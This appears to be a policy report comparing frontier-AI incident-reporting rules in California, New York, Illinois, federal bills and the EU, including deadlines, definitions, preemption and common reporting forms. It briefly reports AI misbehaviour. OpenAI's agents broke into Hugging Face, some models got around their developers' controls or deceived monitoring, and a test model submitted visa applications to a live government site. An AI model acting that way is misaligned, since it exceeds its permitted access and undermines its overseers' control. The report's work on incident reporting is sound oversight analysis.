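A full override could leave a period in which nobody in the United States is entitled to a report. This would happen if the state duties ended when the president signed the law but the federal duty began only after an agency finished its rules.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act could have overridden state laws before the federal duties took effect. It gave a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write three sets of rules. If the bill had become law on 1 March 2027, those rules would have been due on 28 August. None of them concerned incident reporting, so that duty could have started earlier, but the reports were to go to the Under Secretary, whom nobody had yet appointed. The federal duty to publish a safety framework could have started as late as a year after enactment, according to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk.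 If the override had applied at once, developers could have had no enforceable duty for much of that year to publish how they identify and respond to incidents.

If Congress had passed a law in January 2027 that overrode state AI laws immediately but began federal reporting six months later, the developer in the hypothetical hospital incident would have had to notify the AI Office in Brussels but no authority in the United States.

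Federal agencies also often miss their deadlines. The final rule under CIRCIA, the 2022 cyber-incident law, is more than a year late. The Commerce Department missed its deadline for the list of onerous state AI laws by at least three months.

Congress could avoid the problem by delaying the override until the federal duty is in force and an office is ready to receive reports. One of the responses to the FRONTIER Act that Capitol Releases collected urged Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements were ready. A federal minimum avoids the gap altogether. Under the SAFE AI Act, for example, the three states' reporting duties would continue during the 18 months before most of the act's measures start, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem.

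The statute would also need a rule for incidents that developers had discovered but not yet reported when the override began. If a developer learned of an incident in New York on a Monday and the override began that Wednesday, the state's 72-hour deadline would fall on Thursday, after the state had lost its power to enforce it. The federal duty might not cover the incident either if it applied only to incidents discovered after the duty took effect. Congress could close this gap by requiring developers to report any incident whose state deadline had not passed when the override began.

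### The argument over national uniformity

One argument for a single deadline is that companies could otherwise face different rules in every state. The December order says "50 different regulatory regimes" make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed the FRONTIER Act, said it offered clear and uniform standards instead of a 50-state patchwork (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Anthropic made a similar point to California legislators even as it supported SB 53.

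A frontier model can cause harm anywhere in the country, but most states have no right to receive incident reports. A federal office could warn a hospital in Georgia as easily as one in California. It could also compare incidents at different companies and use classified intelligence that Cal OES and DFS may not have. With one deadline, a developer's staff could spend the first days of an emergency dealing with the model instead of working out when each reporting period started.

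The worry about start-ups is less convincing for incident reporting. Few companies can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and so far only three states require these reports. The three states share a definition, so a developer that prepares for the 72-hour deadline has done most of the preparation for the 15-day one. The burden would grow if many more states passed laws with different definitions.

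Supporters of state deadlines do not generally oppose a federal one. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" that lets states adopt stronger protections. Maloy, her Republican co-sponsor, wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would preempt state law so broadly.

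The history of the federal bills supports one argument for keeping state AI laws, which is that Congress can borrow from them. The Obernolte–Trahan draft first used California's 15-day deadline and, if *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* is right, switched to New York's 72 hours within seven weeks. If the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws had passed, Congress would have had no enforceable state deadlines to borrow. States can also keep enforcing their laws when a federal agency will not, which matters under an administration that has asked AI companies to regulate themselves through a voluntary accord.

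Most of the benefits of a national deadline come from creating a federal duty, which Congress could do without ending the state duties. An override would add only the benefit of fewer reports to file, which is small with three states and one shared definition. That benefit does not justify replacing New York's 72-hour deadline with a slower federal one, or ending any state duty before its federal replacement works. The states would lose much less from an override if the federal duty were already in effect, covered everything the states cover and required reports within 72 hours, especially if the states automatically received copies.

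## How the states have changed their deadlines

No state has lengthened its deadline for reporting AI incidents in response to federal pressure. New York kept its 72-hour deadline even though its governor pressed for California's text. Illinois also chose 72 hours, and California still allows 15 days, as its bill did in July 2025. The states did align their definitions of a reportable incident, and New York's now covers fewer events. California officials have been working on a wider definition since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the law has not yet changed.

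### Where the periods came from

The 72-hour period predates the federal campaign against state AI laws and seems to have started in California. In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned of it or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a comparison of the two California bills by the law firm Fisher Phillips, calls this timeline "aggressive".

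New York's legislators used the same period and much the same starting points in the RAISE bill they passed in June 2025, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), a comparison by the trade group CCIA. They did not choose a longer period even though the House of Representatives had already voted for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate had not yet removed.

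California's second attempt, SB 53, gave developers 15 days to report an incident. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee added the 24-hour deadline for warning about imminent threats, which New York and Illinois later adopted. The US Senate had voted to remove the moratorium at the start of that month, so this shorter deadline does not look like a response to federal pressure either. The committee's amendments would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

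### New York's three versions

New York's governor can sign a bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass a second bill with agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul used this procedure for the RAISE Act, as MultiState explains. She signed the June text on 19 December 2025, and lawmakers introduced the second bill in early January.

| | June 2025 bill | December 2025 agreement | March 2026 amendment |
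|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A "safety incident", including events that show an increased risk of critical harm | An incident under a text largely copied from California | California's four categories of critical safety incident |
| When the period starts | Awareness of the incident, or a reasonable belief | A determination (governor's account); a reasonable belief (legislators' account) | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief |
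| Ordinary period | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Attorney General | DFS | DFS |
| Highest fines, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The number of hours stayed the same, but the duty became narrower because the final version dropped the June bill's test of increased risk. The June bill also covered "distilled" models, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. MultiState notes that the final definition of a frontier model leaves them out.

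Other changes broadened the June bill. The amendment lowered the threshold for a large-scale disaster from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. It also removed the condition that limited the bill to models that had cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

The starting point for the deadline changed less than the wording suggests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the final text keeps the June bill's reasonable-belief test.

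#### Why the 72 hours survived

New York's deadline could have changed from 72 hours to 15 days, because Hochul had threatened to replace the bill's text with California's. MultiState reports that her compromise with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, kept the 72-hour deadline, but does not explain why.

The bill's history suggests one reason. Bores introduced it with four demands: a safety plan, an outside review of the plan, protection for employees who report risks, and disclosure of major security incidents. Legislators removed the outside review and the employee protections before they passed the bill. In the December deal, Bores also lost the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Disclosure was one of his two remaining original demands, so he had good reason to defend it.

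Keeping the 72-hour deadline was also less of a burden on companies once the definition was narrower, because a developer that must report only injuries, disasters and dangerous deception will rarely have to meet it.

The choice of DFS to receive the reports may also have made it easier to retain the 72-hour deadline. DFS already requires banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, so its staff know how such a deadline works. The deadline predates the choice of DFS, however, because it was already in the June bill, which sent reports to the Attorney General.

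### What Illinois copied and changed

Illinois took its definition of a critical safety incident from the text that California and New York already shared, and its 72-hour period and reasonable-belief test from New York. In New York, the period can also start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, but Illinois dropped that option. Illinois also added a second recipient for reports and an audit condition for federal substitutes.

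Governor Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, about a month after two members of Congress published a draft bill with a 15-day deadline. Illinois does not appear to have been trying to match the likely federal rule, since that would have meant choosing 15 days. Later in July, the sponsors of the federal bill appear to have shortened their own deadline to 72 hours.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the three states' laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That may help explain why legislators copied California's approach. But Illinois adopted California's definition two weeks before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. California officials then said the definition did not cover that breach.

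### California after the breach

#### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI made three proposals in a LinkedIn post:

- The law should cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation.
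- Developers should have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information.
- Developers should need stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls.

The word "could" means that nobody would have to be injured, so the definition would fit the Hugging Face breach well. It is otherwise narrow, and would not cover outsiders who steal a model's weights, or a model that shuts down a hospital's computers without exposing confidential information. OpenAI did not ask California to change the 15-day deadline, as far as Constantin's account shows.

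Covering models in training would fill a gap. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, so a developer could argue that a half-trained model has not yet crossed the threshold.

The request may also serve OpenAI's interests. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thinks it could protect the company's lead, because competitors may be less able to afford the safeguards. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This objection has some force against mandatory monitoring and security, but much less against incident reports, which cost little to write.

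#### Executive Order N-9-26

California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to AI safety law, in consultation with Cal OES. The recommendations were to include a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. They were also to address outside audits and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

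The order did not change what developers must report, because a governor cannot amend a statute by executive order. Newsom was asking which events should count, and the order did not mention the 15-day period for reporting them.

Newsom said he acted because of the lack of federal action, which he blamed on the president and congressional leaders. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, also points to growing public alarm after the summer's incidents and notes that Newsom had vetoed some of the same ideas two years earlier.

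#### The Institute for Law & AI's amendments

LawAI responded to the order with the most detailed proposal. Its main change would make four kinds of event reportable whether or not harm results:

- someone gains unauthorized access to unreleased model weights, alters them or copies them out;
- a model gets around its developer's controls;
- a model carries out a cyberattack by itself;
- critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption.

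Developers would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that a model materially contributed to, if it involved one of the law's catastrophic dangers or automated AI research. LawAI prefers observable events because companies can recognize them without judging whether catastrophic risk has increased. LawAI would also require companies to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look for them.

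Other amendments would extend the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as anything else they thought important to public safety, public health or national security. Cal OES could add further categories by regulation, so California would not have to wait for new legislation each time models behaved in an unexpected way.

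LawAI also proposes a new 24-hour deadline. Large developers would send Cal OES a risk report every quarter, and would have to update it within 24 hours if a risk substantially exceeded the level they had last reported. If a developer reported in March that its model gave little help with biological weapons, and tests in April showed that it gave expert-level help, the developer would have to tell Cal OES within a day, even though no incident had occurred.

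The word "substantially" in this deadline leaves the developer to judge how much a risk has grown, a weakness LawAI criticizes in the current law. The proposal also does not specify whether the 24 hours start when the risk rises or when the developer learns of the increase, though only the latter would be workable.

Cal OES could share both kinds of report with the federal government and with other states that offered equivalent confidentiality. That would settle the current doubt about whether it can send a report to DFS. Cal OES could also warn other developers exposed to the same failure and compel records and testimony after an incident. The recommendations on sharing do not mention foreign regulators such as the AI Office.

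GovAI, another research organization, published similar conclusions on the day Newsom signed his order. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that incident reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and a trial of a safe harbor for companies that report early.

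#### What each proposal would cover

The table applies the proposals to four events in which nobody is injured, the last of which really happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website between May and August 2026, after a practice form failed to load.

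| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's request | Newsom's order | LawAI's amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test hacks another company and reads its customers' data | Not clearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders steal unreleased model weights | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A model gets around its developer's controls but affects no other company | Only if it deceives the developer and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Probably | Yes |
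| A model submits visa applications to a real government site by mistake | No | Probably not | Possibly | If it counts as a near miss or the developer thinks it important enough |

All three proposals would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face. They differ most on stolen weights. Newsom's order does not clearly address these, because theft by outsiders is not a loss of control over the model.

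#### From recommendations to bills

California published its recommendations on 18 November, two days after the deadline in Newsom's order. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists proposals including expanded incident reporting, independent safety testing and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. The list does not include a new definition of an incident or a new reporting deadline.

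Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had since drafted bills based on the recommendations. Wolffe (2026), in *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, describes a proposal by state senator Josh Becker on the pace of AI development and another by state senator Jerry McNerney on safety standards and evaluations. Her descriptions do not mention incident reporting. Newsom also planned another executive order for the following week, so that agencies could start preparing before the bills pass.

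The decision will probably fall to his successor. A new legislature takes office on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. If legislators pass a bill in the ordinary 2027 session, it will normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or a special session could make it take effect sooner.

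### What a wider definition would do to the federal route

A wider definition would also make it harder for a federal rule to replace California's. The test for a federal substitute is a comparison with the reporting standards "required by this section", so if California requires reports on more events, a federal rule must cover more events too.

Suppose that in spring 2027 Cal OES designates a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline and the states' current four categories, and the legislature then makes every autonomous cyberattack reportable from 1 January 2028. The federal rule would stop being equivalent on that date, even though its text had not changed, and Cal OES would have to revoke the designation.

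If Cal OES proposed the revocation on 1 January, the comment period would last until mid-February. Until the revocation took effect, a developer on the federal route could argue that it did not have to report to anyone an attack that only the new state definition covered. Legislators could prevent this by ending existing designations in the same bill, or Cal OES could start the revocation process before the new definition took effect.

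Cal OES probably has no designation to revoke now, and it has good reason not to make one until the legislature decides on a definition. LawAI's plan to let Cal OES add categories by regulation would make any designation less stable, since each new category could disqualify a federal rule.

The proposed 24-hour risk updates would probably stay outside the federal route altogether, like the quarterly summaries that LawAI's risk reports would replace.

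The federal government may also be moving toward broader reporting. Hoefer reports that in October 2026, the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. That process could cover attacks that the current state definition misses. To qualify in California, it would still have to take the form of a law, regulation or guidance document, and "immediately" would need a clear meaning.

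If California changed its definition, New York's would stay the same. DFS could therefore still accept a federal rule with the current four categories and a 72-hour deadline after Cal OES had rejected it. DFS can add reporting requirements by rule, but that power probably does not let it rewrite a definition in the statute. New York and Illinois would probably need new legislation to match California.

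### Why the state laws became similar

The best-supported explanation is that legislators copied an existing text. The three definitions match almost word for word, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as the inspiration for the New York and Illinois frameworks. The text had not been well tested when Hochul agreed to adopt it in December 2025, since SB 53 had not yet taken effect and no company had reported an incident under it.

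Industry lobbying probably influenced what New York removed from the bill. CCIA asked Hochul to veto it and criticized its fines, its rules on third parties' use of models and its stricter approach to model releases. The final law has fines a tenth as large and no ban on unsafe releases. These changes match what the industry wanted, but that does not prove lobbying caused them. CCIA had also pointed out that New York's reporting period was much shorter than California's, and the final law kept that difference.

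The evidence that fear of preemption changed the deadlines is weak. Hochul announced her deal eight days after President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, but she had to act on the bill by the end of the year anyway, and California's text had been available since September. If she had wanted to answer the complaint about conflicting state rules, she would also have had a strong reason to accept California's 15 days. Newsom did not retreat either. His office attacked the order on the day Trump signed it, in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025).

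The prospect of federal legislation led states to include clauses that let a federal rule replace the state reporting duty. California added its clause three months before Trump's order, and New York and Illinois wrote their own versions. The clauses do not weaken the state deadlines in the meantime.

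## One report or several

Reporting one AI incident to several authorities takes developers some time and raises the risk of contradictory accounts. The burden looks modest while such incidents are rare. The overlap between EU and state law has also already given one regulator a report that another had no clear right to receive. A common form would remove much of the repeated writing with the least new legislation. Cybersecurity officials have been working longer on merging the reports required in their own field, but by late 2026 neither the US federal government nor the EU had finished.

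### What overlapping reports cost

The most common complaint from companies is that reporting takes staff away from the emergency. MeriTalk reported that Robert Silvers, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), made the same point in 2023, saying that hacked companies "need to focus on responding to incidents". *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a position paper by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argues that differing timelines force companies to send updates too early.

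These complaints are plausible, but they include no measurement of the hours lost. Most of the work in an AI incident is finding out what the model did, which the developer has to do anyway. The company in the hypothetical hospital incident could send the same few sentences to California and New York. Under EU and state law, it would have to report to at most five offices (the AI Office, DFS, Cal OES and two in Illinois), plus any national authority in the hospital's country.

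Inconsistent early statements are a more serious problem. The hospital company gave three authorities three different accounts because it wrote to them on different days. With a single report, the company could not correct an early mistake with one authority and leave it uncorrected with another. But a single regulator would still receive a first report and then an update, so it would see the account change.

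Overlapping rules also create legal uncertainty, because lawyers must check under pressure how each law defines its terms and when its deadline starts. But merging the reports would not have answered the hardest questions about the Hugging Face breach, because each concerned the meaning of one law, either the EU's or California's.

### What a second report adds

The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence for overlapping reporting duties. The AI Office received a report and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta, while California officials thought SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report. If only California had required reports, OpenAI would have had no clear duty to tell any regulator about the breach.

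That benefit comes from having different definitions, but California, New York and Illinois share one. If an event falls outside that definition, none of the three states requires a report, regardless of how many offices collect them.

Separate state reports are still useful because the recipients have different powers. The AI Office can order a model off the EU market, Cal OES can organize an emergency response in Los Angeles, and DFS can write new reporting rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice of who receives reports as one of seven basic design decisions. It also discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies. In US aviation, for example, pilots can report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

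Sending a report to several offices also makes it harder for one of them to hold it without acting. The evidence for this is indirect. In September 2026, the EU's Court of Auditors criticized the bloc's response to major cyber incidents, according to *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident Response* (Muncaster, 2026). If authorities do not reliably pass information to one another, it is safer for the developer to tell each of them directly. But five offices with the same report may each assume that another is dealing with it. Naming a lead authority for each incident would reduce that risk, and every office would still get the report.

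The overlap between EU and state reporting is more useful than the overlap among the three states, so merging the states' reports first would lose the least.

### The federal inventory of 2023

Officials have counted overlapping reporting duties in cybersecurity. CIRCIA, the 2022 cyber-incident law, required DHS to set up a council to coordinate federal reporting rules. DHS published the resulting report in September 2023, with contributions from leaders of 33 departments and agencies (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023, *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*).

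The council found 45 reporting requirements in force at 22 federal agencies and expected seven more, IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* (2023) reported. Together these make up the 52 "in-effect or proposed" requirements that the law firm Wiley cites in *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). Its main recommendations were:

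- a standard definition of a reportable cyber incident and a common form, according to Federal News Network;
- model timelines and triggers, according to Industrial Cyber's *DHS proposes harmonizing cyber incident reporting for critical infrastructure entities*;
- a single reporting portal, according to The Washington Times (2023).

The counts show how fragmented the rules were, but they don't measure the burden of complying. Many of the requirements apply to a single industry, so no company had to meet all 45. The counts also leave out how many reports companies filed and how long each one took.

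Progress since then has been slow. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a review by Congress's auditors, reports that DHS proposed its own general reporting rule in March 2024. The rule was still not final in November 2026, and it will add another reporting duty.

Progress has been slow partly because many of the duties rest on separate statutes. An agency can usually adopt a new form by itself, but it cannot drop a deadline that Congress has set. AI reporting has only a handful of regimes so far, and three of them share a definition, so merging them now should be much easier than after another twenty states have acted.

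### The EU's single entry point

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), proposed in November, would create a single portal for reporting cybersecurity incidents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it. The proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The portal would take reports under five existing laws, according to Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting*:

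| Law | What it covers |
|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Cybersecurity of essential and important services, including hospitals |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Breaches of personal data |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial companies' computer systems |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) | Physical and other disruptions to critical services |
| eIDAS Regulation | Digital identity and trust services |

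The Commission also planned to add rules for electricity and aviation. The proposal would mainly change where companies send NIS2 reports. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the triggers, contents and deadlines would stay the same, and that the portal would forward each report to the right national authority.

The plan did not cover incident reports under the AI Act. *Regulatory Simplification*, by the telecoms company Telefónica, described AI incident reporting as "not yet included", and DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to add it. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, may have made some change to the AI Act, because the title of its *Digital Omnibus* lists that act among the laws to amend and the title of the Commission's version does not. This is weak evidence that AI incident reports are now included, since the title gives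 no reason for the addition.

Under the Commission's plan, the hospital group in the hypothetical incident could use one portal for its NIS2 and data-protection notices. The AI company would still report separately to the AI Office.

#### Why the member states resisted

The European Commission's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) argued in February that one portal could technically handle the different legal requirements. The following month, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden raised three main objections in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). National response teams help victims as well as collecting reports, and a central portal would come between the teams and the victims. Most organizations operate in only one or a few member states, so they would gain little from the portal. And a single store of reports from 27 countries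 would be an attractive target for attackers.

CENTR, an association of national internet-domain registries, says that even a multinational company typically answers to one member state for these reports, based on where it is established.

These objections are weaker for frontier AI. Only a few companies make frontier models, they sell them across the EU, and they already report to a central office in Brussels. The security objection still applies, because a report on how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the escape.

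By June, the Council's presidency had replaced the portal with a looser arrangement, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). Each member state would set up its own entry point, while ENISA would run an information point on reporting duties and develop open-source software that states could use for their entry points. More than a dozen member states supported that approach, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*.

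The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council wants national portals instead of an EU one. Negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position, which it had not done when White wrote on 22 October.

### Four ways to merge AI reports

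The hospital incident shows how different designs would work. In the version where the danger is over, the company establishes on Friday 5 February 2027 that its model was involved, and learns on Tuesday 9 February that the patient has died. The table also includes Illinois.

| Design | What the company sends | When authorities hear |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | An EU report to one office and a state report to four | AI Office by 10 February; New York and Illinois by 12 February; California by 24 February |
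| Common form | The same form to five offices | Same dates |
| Forwarding portal | One form, once | All by 10 February, if the portal forwards at once |
| Mutual recognition among the states | An EU report to the AI Office and a state report to New York | AI Office by 10 February; New York by 12 February; the others only if someone sends them a copy |
| Strictest deadline | An EU report to one office and a state report to four | All by 10 February |

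#### A common form

The form would combine the Code's nine items with two that only the states ask for: why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The company would fill in what it knew by 10 February and send later versions of the same document to the other offices.

Agencies could do most of this without new legislation. The Commission wrote its own template and could revise it. DFS can add reporting requirements by rule. SB 53 lists what Cal OES's reporting system must include, which probably allows optional fields, but making them compulsory might require an amendment.

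The main drawback is that the states would see more than their laws require. The hospital company's EU report would mention the near misses its model had in January, and the company's lawyers might not want those in California's files if the patient's family sued. A short common section with a separate EU annex would solve this, and the company would still describe the event only once.

#### A portal that forwards

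A portal would save the company four submissions. It would also get the report to California two weeks before the state's own deadline.

The EU already has a single-report system under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. On 11 September 2026, ENISA opened a portal for manufacturers to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. According to Markovic (2026), *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, the manufacturer files once with a national response team, which then forwards the notice to its counterparts wherever the product is available, and ENISA normally receives a copy at the same time.

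In the first release, a manufacturer that sends a notice to the wrong national team may have to file again, because the notice can be invalid. Companies must type each notice into a web form, since their own software cannot yet submit it. The portal serves only one law, with one set of deadlines. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, both counted from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event.

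An AI portal would have to handle several definitions of a reportable incident. Suppose the company had filed on 10 February without knowing of any injury. The AI Office would have been entitled to the report, but the states would not have been. The portal could let the developer choose the recipients, which would keep the law as it is, or send every report to every regulator, which would in effect give the states the EU's wider definition.

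Cal OES and DFS could probably agree to share a portal under their existing powers. Legislators might still need to extend California's public-records exemption to copies held outside Cal OES. A transatlantic portal would be harder because the EU limits the sharing of confidential reports with foreign regulators. Those limits would matter less if the portal only forwarded reports and kept no copies, because the company itself would then be making each disclosure.

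#### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, a report to one authority would satisfy the duty to report to another. The states' deemed-compliance clauses allow this only for federal rules, so California, New York and Illinois would all have to amend their statutes. Including the EU would also require amending Article 55 of the AI Act.

This design removes the most reports, but it also loses the most information. If a company could choose where to report, it would pick the authority with the latest deadline, which in the hospital incident is California. New York would then learn of the incident on 24 February instead of 12 February, or not at all. To prevent this, the states could recognize only reports that met the shortest deadline among them and require the company to send copies to the other states, as New York already does for federal reports.

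Letting EU and state reports count for each other would be riskier, because each definition of an incident covers events the other doesn't. A developer whose model deceived its monitoring could have to report that to California but not to the AI Office, so California would have no EU report to accept.

#### The strictest deadline

Companies can adopt this design on their own, since no law prevents them from reporting early. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the EU's data-protection rules.

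A legal rule that made the earliest due date govern every report would need to set a minimum period after each duty begins. In the hospital incident, New York has the shortest period, 72 hours, but the EU has the earliest due date, 10 February. If that date governed, the company would have only until then to tell the states about a death it learned of on 9 February. If the EU's two-day deadline for infrastructure had applied, the due date would have been 7 February, before the company had any duty to the states.

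In a simpler version, California would replace its 15-day deadline with a 72-hour one and adopt the reasonable-belief test. That would take one statutory amendment and add little work for any developer that already has to report to New York within 72 hours. EU deadlines could stay as they are, although the AI Office would sometimes learn of an incident after the states did. Shortening them would mean revising the Code for its signatories and amending the AI Act to bind everyone else.

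As part of simplification, the Council presidency's June text would also give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a personal-data breach, and would require them to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk.

A common form is the best of the four designs to start with, because it saves work without reducing the information any authority receives or delaying its report. A developer can then send the form to every authority on the earliest due date.

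### International proposals

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has drafted something close to a common form. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* is meant to let countries report incidents the same way while responding according to their own policies.

The OECD began with 88 criteria for describing an AI system or incident, drawn from four sources that included a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. It says it cut these to 29 based on their relevance, their frequency, and the views of policymakers and experts. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident. The framework is a policy paper, so developers have no duty to use it, and EU, California and New York laws still determine what a report must contain and when it is due.

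The OECD framework could still supply shared terms. If the Commission, Cal OES and DFS used them to describe harms and models, they could compare reports even before they agreed on one form. But the framework covers all kinds of AI, so frontier developers would also need fields for matters such as stolen weights and internal use.

OpenAI has also called for common standards, but its proposals are less specific. After reports of more misbehavior by its agents in September 2026, it wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for "when and how we share misalignment incidents", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It promised a framework within weeks and said it was working with dozens of regulators worldwide.

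That month OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has also said it will advocate "compatible" international approaches to measuring capabilities, managing risk and preserving human control. It does not list incident reporting there, though it would fit under managing risk.

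A company's own standard could improve what reports contain, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which incidents to report, because regulators have disputed OpenAI's judgment on that question.

### Why a common form is easier to agree than a common definition

Authorities that want different information can still share one form. If the AI Office needs a root cause and California needs to know about internal use, the form can include both questions, and each office can ignore the answers it does not need. Different definitions of an incident are harder to reconcile. For example, a theft of model weights that hurts nobody counts in the EU but not in California. A shared definition would either widen California's duty, so companies would have to report more events, or narrow the EU's, so regulators would lose reports they now receive.

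The EU's negotiations fit this explanation. The June text kept a common template for data-breach notices, but on incident reporting as a whole the presidency replaced "unified approach" with "further harmonisation". The six governments that opposed the portal wanted to align deadlines and templates first and definitions last. But they also left agreement on a common set of data until that last step, which suggests that a common form alone has limited use, since officials cannot fully settle what to ask until they know which events they are asking about.

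Common definitions are easier to adopt where no reporting duty is in force yet. New York and Illinois were in that position on frontier AI when they copied California's definitions. To share a definition, the EU and California would both have to change duties that already bind developers. The OECD has also been developing a shared definition of an AI incident, according to its *AI Incidents*, but countries can accept it without changing what any company must report.

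Without that change, a common form would not have given California a report on the Hugging Face breach.
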